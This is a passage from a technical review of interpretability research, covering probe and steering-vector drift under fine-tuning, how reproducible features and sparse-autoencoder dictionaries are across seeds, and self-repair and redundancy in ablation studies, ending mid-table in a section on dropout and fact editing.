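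The rotation example suggests that this happens because a rotation does the most damage when it mixes a feature with something else that varies. In the reasoning models, loss of alignment alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was into directions along which the prompts barely varied. However, AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so an alarm set at a fixed score could still need adjusting.

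How far the representations move depends on the kind of training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that the activations of checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone had hardly changed from the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. For the reasoning models, the similarities ranged from 0.79 to 0.96.

Drift also depends on the position in the text. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The probes transferred with little loss at the positions of the text itself. From the middle of the network onwards, post-training mainly affected the positions after the text, where the model forms its answer. A probe that reads the final position may therefore need refitting sooner than one that reads the text.

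By contrast, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. The information was still there, because Dingeto could restore the probes in all nine cases without labels, by fitting an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) between the old and new models' activations on the same inputs. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the representation had also been stretched or sheared, which changed distances within it. The linear theory of drift, in which representations only rotate in the long run, does not cover this.

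It is unclear why Dingeto's probes failed and Tsatsos's kept working. The models, the training and the content the probes read all differed, and the number of steps is a poor measure of how far the weights moved. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) shows that probe design also matters. It trained probes on early pretraining checkpoints to predict the model's benchmark performance. On the language model OLMo 3, a probe of one design trained at step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while the AUC of another design dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

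### Steering directions and sparse autoencoders

Directions used for steering need a separate check, because they can tolerate different changes than probes do. A rotation into directions where the inputs don't vary leaves a probe unaffected, but it weakens a steering vector's intended effect and may add others, because steering pushes the activations whether or not they normally vary that way. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction associated with refusing harmful requests while three language models were instruction fine-tuned. The direction moved gradually throughout, with the largest shift early on, in some cases after a single pass through the data. Steering with the original direction could therefore become less reliable even after brief fine-tuning.

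SAEs trained on a base model do not always work well on its chat version. Tsatsos recounts an experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at next-word prediction, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, however, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. He also cites a 2026 comparison across three model families, in which base SAEs reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse and their features fired in different patterns.

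Reinforcement learning again seems to disturb representations less. *SAEPO* (2026) kept a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a small Qwen3 model fixed while training the model on mathematics and code. Of the 1,000 features most often active before training, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This supports reusing the SAE, but a feature can stay frequently active and still come to respond to different inputs.

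*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses frozen SAEs to measure what fine-tuning changes, on the correct grounds that any difference in a fixed SAE's output must come from the model. But as in the rotation example, rotating a layer and its readout together would change which SAE features fire without changing anything the network computes. A large difference in SAE features is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned or lost a concept, unless the difference remains after a realignment like Dingeto's.

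A single SAE may not be enough to follow features through the whole of pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied the output matrix of Pythia-160M, which turns the model's last activations into scores for each possible next word. An SAE fitted to the final version of this matrix failed on early versions. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint could reconstruct the matrix at that checkpoint, but they gave no common list of features to follow through training. A dictionary trained on many checkpoints at once gave such a list, but needed extra parameters for each checkpoint.

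Developers can also limit how far representations move. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalises rotation of the dominant directions in the pretrained weights. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this kept the average hidden states closer to the original model's. An individual feature direction can still move when the averages stay close, so a probe or steering vector would still need testing on the fine-tuned model.

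## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features

Two training runs with different seeds differ in their initial weights, data order, dropout masks and any random changes to the examples (augmentation, such as flipping an image). Runs with the same seed can also differ, because a processor that adds the same numbers in a different order can round the sum differently. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

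Changing the seed usually changes several sources of randomness at once, so simply comparing two runs can't show which one made them differ. Branching experiments can, because the two runs are identical up to a chosen point.

### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for *k* steps and made two copies of it. They then finished training each copy with its own random data order and augmentation, and measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the two copies' final weights. At the midpoint of this line, each weight is the average of its values in the two copies.

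The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two ends. If the copies have error rates of 8% and 9% and the error peaks at 40% between them, the barrier is 31.5 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues counted a network as stable if the barrier was below 2 points. They repeated the experiment for many values of *k* to find out when each network became stable:

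| Network | Images | Share of training after which a new data order no longer caused a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the four larger networks were copied before the first training step, the test error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than it did on the test images, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the copying points tried.

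Copies made later also have fewer training steps in which to diverge, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training the copies for a full-length run regardless of *k*. The barriers were the same as before, so the pattern depended on the state of the network at the time of copying.

### Changing a single weight

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) removed the remaining randomness by training two copies on the same batches and augmentations in the same order, with deterministic arithmetic. The copies differed only by a single disturbance to the weights of one of them. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier at the end. The same disturbances had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. After half of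 training, only disturbances about a tenth as large as the initial weights still caused a barrier.

Rounding differences are smaller than any of the disturbances described, but they recur at every step. Two runs with the same seed on non-deterministic hardware may therefore plausibly end up separated by a barrier, although the experiment excluded rounding differences and so did not test this.

Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they learned the same features. Suppose one run ends with the two-unit network from the first section and the other ends with the same network with its hidden units swapped. Both networks output 5 for each of the inputs (1, 2) and (1, 0). Averaging their weights gives each unit incoming weights of (1.5, 0.25) and an output weight of 1.5, so the outputs become 6 and 4.5, a barrier caused entirely by the order of the units.

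Kwok and colleagues tested for this by reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. This did not shrink the barriers, so Kwok and colleagues concluded that the copies really differed in function. Their matching algorithm is approximate and might have missed a better ordering. But earlier work they cite used such matching to lower the barriers between networks with different initial weights, so the method can find matches when they exist.

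The training settings also affected how far the copies diverged. Batches four times as large and a longer warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered the barriers, while Adam and weight decay raised them. A wide, shallow network was the most stable, but no combination removed the barriers caused by disturbances at the very start of training.

In these image classifiers, noise in the first few percent of training (or the first fifth, for larger ones) determines which low-loss region a run ends in. Later noise moves the weights around inside that region. The pattern is less consistent in fine-tuned language models. Pretrained networks are generally much more stable than new ones, but on two of five language tasks, a version of BERT had larger barriers when fine-tuned from the final pretraining checkpoint than from checkpoints at 1% and 10% of pretraining. Kwok and colleagues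 also found that longer pretraining reduced stability in an OLMo model. They suspect that overfitting to the pretraining data explains the BERT result, but have not shown it.

### What each measure of agreement ignores

Barriers are measured from losses, so testing whether networks share features requires comparing their activations on the same inputs. Common approaches include neuron matching and linear alignment. Neuron matching, which de Varda and colleagues used, pairs the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly. The result does not depend on the order of the neurons or the scale of each. Linear alignment fits the linear map that best predicts one network's activations from the other's, ideally scoring it on inputs not used for fitting. Because the map can be any linear one, the score also does not depend on rotation, stretching or shearing.

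Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities between inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and each column shifted to have a mean of zero, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

It is 1 if the representations agree up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

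For example, suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent features with variance 1, and the first network has two neurons with activations $(4x_1, x_2)$. The measures then give:

| Second network | Average correlation of matched neurons | Average share of a neuron's variance that a linear map predicts | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons swapped: $(x_2, 4x_1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Representation rotated by 45 degrees | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
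| First neuron scaled down: $(x_1, x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second feature replaced: $(4x_1, x_3)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.996 |

The last row matters most for interpretability. The second network doesn't encode $x_2$ at all, yet CKA is almost perfect because $x_1$ accounts for most of the variance. A high CKA score is therefore poor evidence that two networks share a weak or rare feature. CKA can also fall when both networks encode the same features in the same neurons, as in the third row.

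Kwok and colleagues compared representations using an angular version of CKA, in which 0 degrees means identical and 90 degrees means unrelated. The angle tended to be larger after earlier and stronger disturbances. It was above zero even for copies with no loss barrier between them, so ending in the same low-loss region did not make their representations identical.

These differences between measures partly explain why older studies, mostly of image networks, disagree. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) lists one study that found very low similarity between networks with different initial weights, and another that found that networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces with different basis vectors. A third study used a linear map to join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, with little loss of performance. All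 three results can hold for the same pair of networks.

### Language models trained from several seeds

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens, found each neuron's best match in each of the other four models and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted the average for the best matches in randomly rotated layers to get the neuron's excess correlation. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they say this threshold has no principled basis.

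Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and was 4.2% in the small GPT-2. The models may still have learned the same features, because two models can encode the same features in different mixtures of neurons, as in the second row of the table above.

The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to tokens that begin with a particular letter, one to the token after a comma, and another to medical text. The universal neurons also rarely fired and had strongly negative biases, like the neurons in Bricken and colleagues' noisy autoencoders. Noise might therefore increase the number of universal neurons, but none of these studies tested this.

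*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the models' loss, so they contribute to the models' predictions.

Comparisons at a coarser level show more agreement. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It found that task performance, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale layout in maps of the internal structure of four models. One part of that layout, which the paper calls the "spacing fin", went through different stages in different runs. A group of tokens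 split off from the main body of the map in only two of the four, and the cause of this difference is unknown.

This combination of similar overall structure and mostly different neurons is roughly what the theory of gradient noise predicts for linear networks, where separate runs produce the same distances but different neurons. It only weakly supports the theory, because training on the same text could make models similar for many other reasons.

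### Dropout and batch size

None of the experiments described here trained networks at several dropout rates and measured how well networks from different seeds agreed. Dropout could raise or lower this agreement. It can make the neuron axes special, which should help neurons match across runs. But it also encourages redundancy, and a feature spread over several partly overlapping neurons has no single matching neuron in another run. Dropout masks also add noise early in training, when small disturbances have the largest effect.

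There is slightly more evidence on batch size, but it comes from two studies of different questions. Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches brought copies of a network closer together, but those copies shared their initial weights and received identical batches. The result therefore shows that larger batches made training less sensitive to a disturbance, not that they made networks with different initial weights agree. Ziyin and colleagues compared separately initialised networks and found that batch size made little difference to their alignment, though only in two-layer ReLU networks on artificial data.

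Whether weight decay makes separately trained networks more alike depends on how they are compared. It drove Kwok and colleagues' copies further apart, but in Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoder it helped separate runs agree on distances. A setting can make runs end in different regions of weight space and still make their representations more similar in shape.

### Several SAEs for one model

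Much of the published evidence on how random seeds affect learned features concerns SAEs, not the models they are used to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the activations of one fixed language model, using the same data in the same order and varying only the initial weights.

Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

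By this rule, SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. SAEs with about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automated test. The feature matched with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. A feature's absence from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

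### How the threshold affects the figure

The cosine similarity of two directions is 0.87 when they are 30 degrees apart, 0.71 at 45 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees. A threshold of 0.7 therefore accepts directions up to 46 degrees apart, so two features counted as shared can still differ considerably. But the threshold is far above the similarity expected by chance. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, a random direction's best match among 16,384 other random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.14.

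The number of features that count as shared depends on the matching threshold. If five features have best-match scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.30, four count as shared at a threshold of 0.65, three at 0.7 and two at 0.8. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold in their study of 96 SAEs for GPT-2, the share of stable features fell for every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Comparisons made at the same threshold are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

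The matching procedure matters less, since both studies got nearly the same results whether they paired features one-to-one or allowed several to share a partner. The two studies' figures are still not directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test, and used dictionaries an eighth of the size of the ones for Llama.

### Why some features never settle

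Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. In their main experiment, with 16,384 features and a billion training tokens, about 52% were stable and 10% unstable. When they varied SAE training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, so longer training does not seem to eliminate unstable features.

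Gerasimov and colleagues tested a possible cause of unstable features on synthetic data in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the other 80 almost perfectly every time. The features they learned for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions in a plane can reconstruct the data about equally well. The test shows that this mechanism is enough to cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge that it does not establish that all unstable features in GPT-2 arise this way.

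In GPT-2, the unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor". Stable features more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "so as to". GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only descriptions of the features.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well. A convincing description is therefore not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, so it is useful to also check whether the feature recurs across seeds.

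The type of SAE also matters. A standard SAE uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty, TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. With about 60 active features per token, the results were:

| SAE type | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
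| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible type of SAE also reconstructed the activations worst. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between standard SAEs than between TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by collecting the features that recurred most often across several SAEs and briefly training a new SAE initialized with them. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train the source SAEs, though a modest number was enough.

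### Data, dictionary size and constraints

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well while its features are still changing with more training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference. But for one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million.

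They also proved that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it will find the same features as one trained on all of it, provided that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the features. Features that share a plane, as in the synthetic test, can violate the uniqueness condition. More data would then improve agreement only up to a point, which fits the plateau at 8%.

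The features of very small dictionaries match much better across seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning into categories. They retrained it with five seeds and matched the features of every pair of runs at a similarity threshold of 0.7. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched, with a mean similarity of 0.886. The SAE was trained on activations averaged over each sentence, which removes much of the fine detail that a large dictionary has to divide up.

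The result supports Venhoff and colleagues' 15 categories as a reproducible summary, but it doesn't show that large dictionaries are reliable. Reproducible features also may not be the ones the model uses. Venhoff and colleagues note that the directions a sparse autoencoder finds explain variance but need not cause behaviour, so they trained separate vectors to steer the model.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, tried to make large dictionaries more stable by removing some of the SAE's freedom. In a normal SAE, a feature's encoder and decoder directions can be almost perpendicular. They force the inner product of the two to equal 1 for every feature. If $d$ is the decoder direction and $a$ a freely trainable vector, the encoder direction is

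$$e=a+\frac{1-a\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d.$$

For $d=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $a=(1, 0)$, this gives $e=(1.24, 0.32)$, and $e\cdot d=1$. Ignoring the bias, the activation vector $3d$ produces an entry of 3, which the decoder turns back into exactly $3d$.

On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 features, SAEs trained this way agreed better across seeds throughout training and reconstructed the activations better. The constraint cannot guarantee a unique dictionary, because the decoder can still learn any directions and the encoder can still vary orthogonally to them. Some of the gain may also come from faster learning instead of a more reproducible end point. The SAEs were trained on 50 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that features were far from settled at that amount.

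Claims that SAEs learn the same features also need to be checked for shared starting points. Brzozowski and Chung report that another method, Archetypal SAEs, appeared stable because it gave every run the same initialisation. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about a study that matched features between adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models, because the SAEs for all the layers started from the same seed.

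### Separating the model from the tool

Disagreement between SAEs for one fixed model is not evidence that the model's own representation is unstable, since every SAE receives the same activations.

When researchers use SAEs to compare separately trained models, some of the disagreement may come from the SAEs rather than the models. Suppose 60% of SAE features recur between two language models. If 75% recur between two SAEs trained on the same model, the SAEs could account for 25 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, and only the other 15 would suggest that the models differ. If 95% recur within one model, the same 60% is much stronger evidence that the models differ. The comparison therefore needs several models, and several SAEs trained from independent starting points for each model.

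## Ablating and editing networks that store information redundantly

Redundancy can make an important unit look irrelevant in an ablation. Dropout encourages networks to duplicate units, at least when the outputs are linear, so networks trained with it could be especially hard to study by ablation.

### Single and joint ablations

Suppose units A and B both output 1 when a feature is present, while unit C responds to something else. The next layer computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, which is 1 if at least one of A and B is active. With the feature present, ablation gives:

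| Units ablated | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | −1 |

Ablating A or B alone has no effect, so each looks as irrelevant as C. Ablating both has an effect of 1, which shows that the network needs one of them. The amount by which this joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects, which is 0, measures how far the two units can replace each other.

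If the next layer simply adds the duplicates' outputs, ablating one copy still reveals part of their joint effect. When the first section split a unit into two copies, removing one copy cut the output from 5 to 3.5, and removing both would cut it to 2. Each copy has half the effect of the original unit, and the two effects add up to the joint one. The exact argument that dropout rewards duplicates assumes this kind of additive readout, so it does not imply that single ablations will miss duplicates entirely.

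The computation needed for joint ablation grows quickly with the number of units removed together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and 2¹⁴⁴ (more than 10⁴³) combinations of all sizes. Testing pairs is not always enough, because if any one of three units can perform a function alone, removing two of them changes nothing.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

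*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case of hidden redundancy in a language model. The paper examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". The model scores the correct name higher than the other in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average lead of 3.56 logits (the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities). Three attention heads in the later layers, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

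Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names. This removes information about the right name but keeps the rest. The lead fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the others varied more in what they did, such as copying the wrong name.

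Redundancy is a problem for anyone who wants to list all the components behind a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' final list had 26 heads and reproduced 87% of the model's lead on its own. But if a model has two interchangeable paths, a list with only one of them would pass this test too. They therefore added a second test, completeness, in which the listed heads and the full model should respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. A list of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could only try a sample. They found no large gap between the two responses when they removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads, but a search for bad cases found subsets with gaps as large as 3.09 logits.

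If some of the important heads are already known, searching for the others takes fewer evaluations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known heads, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. In the example above, if A is known, the effect of ablating B grows from 0 to 1, while that of ablating C stays at 0. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, this takes 284 evaluations instead of a search through all combinations.

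The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depended on removing the right heads. The method's main limitation is that it needs a known starting set. If three units were interchangeable, removing one would expose neither of the other two.

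Measurements by Gong and colleagues confirm that the backups carry much of the behaviour. Ablating the three name movers cut the lead by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. (The intact model is the same, so the starting value is probably lower because the test sentences differ.) The backups' contribution to the lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. When Gong and colleagues ablated the backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. If the readout were purely additive and no other components responded, the damage would have equalled the sum.

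The search is less reliable outside this well-studied case. In 12 tests on the name movers and three other kinds of head, growth in effect correlated positively with independently measured compensation 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Self-repair in a model without dropout

GPT-2 was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout had caused the backups, because it trains a model to cope with missing parts. They did not test the idea, and asked whether other models would compensate in the same way.

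Compensation for ablated layers has appeared in a model trained without dropout of units or layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport a named athlete plays, and ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with that layer's output from other prompts.

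They compared each layer's direct effect, which is the amount the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with the change in that score when they ablated the layer. They expected ablation to lower the score by at least the direct effect, since later layers also lose an input. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than that.

Later layers partly compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less after the ablation. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, and these responses together then restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues call the increase in other attention layers the Hydra effect. Such compensation is generally called self-repair.

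Their result disproves the claim that self-repair requires dropout. They conclude that it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues proposed dropout as the cause in GPT-2 small, and the same effect can have different causes in different models.

McGrath and colleagues offer another possible cause, which they call natural dropout. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, a network that can work without that component would have an advantage. Noisy weight updates could then encourage redundancy even without dropout masks. They stress that this is a conjecture, and nobody has tested it in the work described here.

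### Compensation without a spare copy

Networks can self-repair without duplicated information. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the output improved after the ablation.

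One of the causes they found is normalisation. Before computing the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream and lowers the factor to *S′*, so everything that remains is amplified. If a head contributes $c$ to a score of $z$ and the ablation removes that contribution entirely, the score changes by

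$$\Delta z=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z-\frac{S}{S'}\,c .$$

For example, suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio of the two factors is 1.02. The score then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Another cause is that some components normally oppose others. Suppose unit 1 adds 1 to a score and unit 2 responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Ablating unit 1 removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like compensation for 70% of the loss, but unit 2 never stored what unit 1 stored. Joint ablation distinguishes this case from duplication:

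| Relation between the units | Intact | Unit 1 ablated | Unit 2 ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is active and suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 becomes active only without unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 opposes unit 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are identical, so telling a working duplicate from a dormant backup requires measuring unit 2's activation in the intact network.

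Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair is opposition of this kind. They weakened a signal in steps instead of removing it all at once. The downstream response should jump if a dormant backup switches on at some point, but follow a straight line if the opposition is steady. They first selected downstream units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, then tested four instruction-tuned models on judging whether statements are true. Of the 81 units, 68 responded reliably to the strength of the signal. Straight lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths fairly well.

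Among these 68 units, 52 contributed more as the signal weakened and 16 contributed less. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that the test could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven contributed more as the signal weakened. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads are essential after the ablation. They too found that the backups contributed gradually more as they removed more name movers, and the backups already contributed before any ablation. "Backup" may therefore be a misleading name for heads that are always partly active and respond to how much name copying remains to be done.

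### How much dropout explains

The difference between the 95% and 70% figures for GPT-2 small and Chinchilla does not show how much dropout contributes to self-repair, because the two experiments differed in almost everything else. The models had different sizes and training data. One experiment removed three chosen heads and measured how much higher one name scored than another, while the other removed whole layers and measured the score of a single answer.

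Model size alone can make a large difference to how well a network compensates for ablation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the name test on six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model made up for the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up for only about a quarter. Much of the gap came from heads that normally suppress the right name. These heads lowered its lead by 1.1 logits in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so reducing their suppression could make up for less of the loss in the larger model.

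Gupta and colleagues tested only one training run of each size, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Still, GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters and the Chinchilla model has 7 billion, so the two could well differ in self-repair even if both had been trained with the same dropout rate.

Whether dropout explains backup heads also depends on where it is applied. Dropout on the combined output of an attention layer removes individual entries of a vector to which all the heads have contributed, never a whole head. A head's signal could survive this if it were spread across more entries, without a second head. Dropout on the attention weights better explains backup heads, because it can briefly cut a head off from the word it is supposed to copy.

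Dropout might reduce some kinds of self-repair. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families it was negative, about −0.2 on average, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one added. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be because both use dropout after the attention and MLP blocks.

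That would fit the variance formula for dropout, which penalises large contributions that cancel. If the explanation is right, dropout could encourage duplicates and discourage opposition between layers, so it could increase or reduce self-repair overall. But the seven families differ in many ways, and including dropout in a model's design has no effect if the developers set its rate to zero. Opposition also occurs in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found two heads that consistently lower the score of the correct name.

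A proper test would train the same model with and without dropout, then compare single and joint ablations in each version. None of these self-repair studies did this.

### Editing facts in models with and without dropout

Liu, Bauer and Manning did train language models that differed only in dropout, for *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, but they examined the models by editing facts and not by ablation. Their main question was whether dropout helps when a model sees each text only once. They trained BERT-base, which fills in masked words, on 10 billion tokens of web text, and two sizes of Pythia, which predict the next token, on a large mixed collection called the Pile:

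| Model | Dropout rates | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110 million parameters | 0 and 0.1 | Loss, SQuAD, MNLI |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0, 0.3, and 0.3 in early training only | Loss, BLiMP |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0 and 0.3, plus 0.15 for loss only | Loss, BLiMP |

(The paper's appendix refers to BERT-Large, but the main text and the parameter count in the figures point to BERT-base.)

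The models trained without dropout did better on every measure. They had lower loss on held-out text, and the Pythia models scored higher on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. BERT pretrained without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and marginally better at determining whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The researchers fine-tuned both versions of BERT with dropout for these two tasks, so the difference came from pretraining.

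Early dropout did not help either. In 2023, Zhuang Liu and colleagues had proposed using dropout only at the start of training to reduce underfitting. Liu, Bauer and Manning switched it off after 35% of training in the smaller Pythia model, but the model still had higher loss and a lower BLiMP score than one trained without dropout. In the larger model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3. The original BERT used 0.1, so the Pythia results at 0.3 probably overstate the harm from dropout at ordinary rates.

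The editing experiments used only BERT. The researchers took facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and shuffled the objects among facts with the same relation, so an edit might have to make the model name Rome as the capital of France. They then tested the edited model on the altered fact, using phrasings that had not been part of the edit.

MEND trains a small extra network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a change to the model's weights, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about unrelated facts. ReFT keeps the model's weights fixed and learns to adjust the hidden activations within a small subspace.

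| Editing method | Range of success rates | Difference between dropout rates of 0 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
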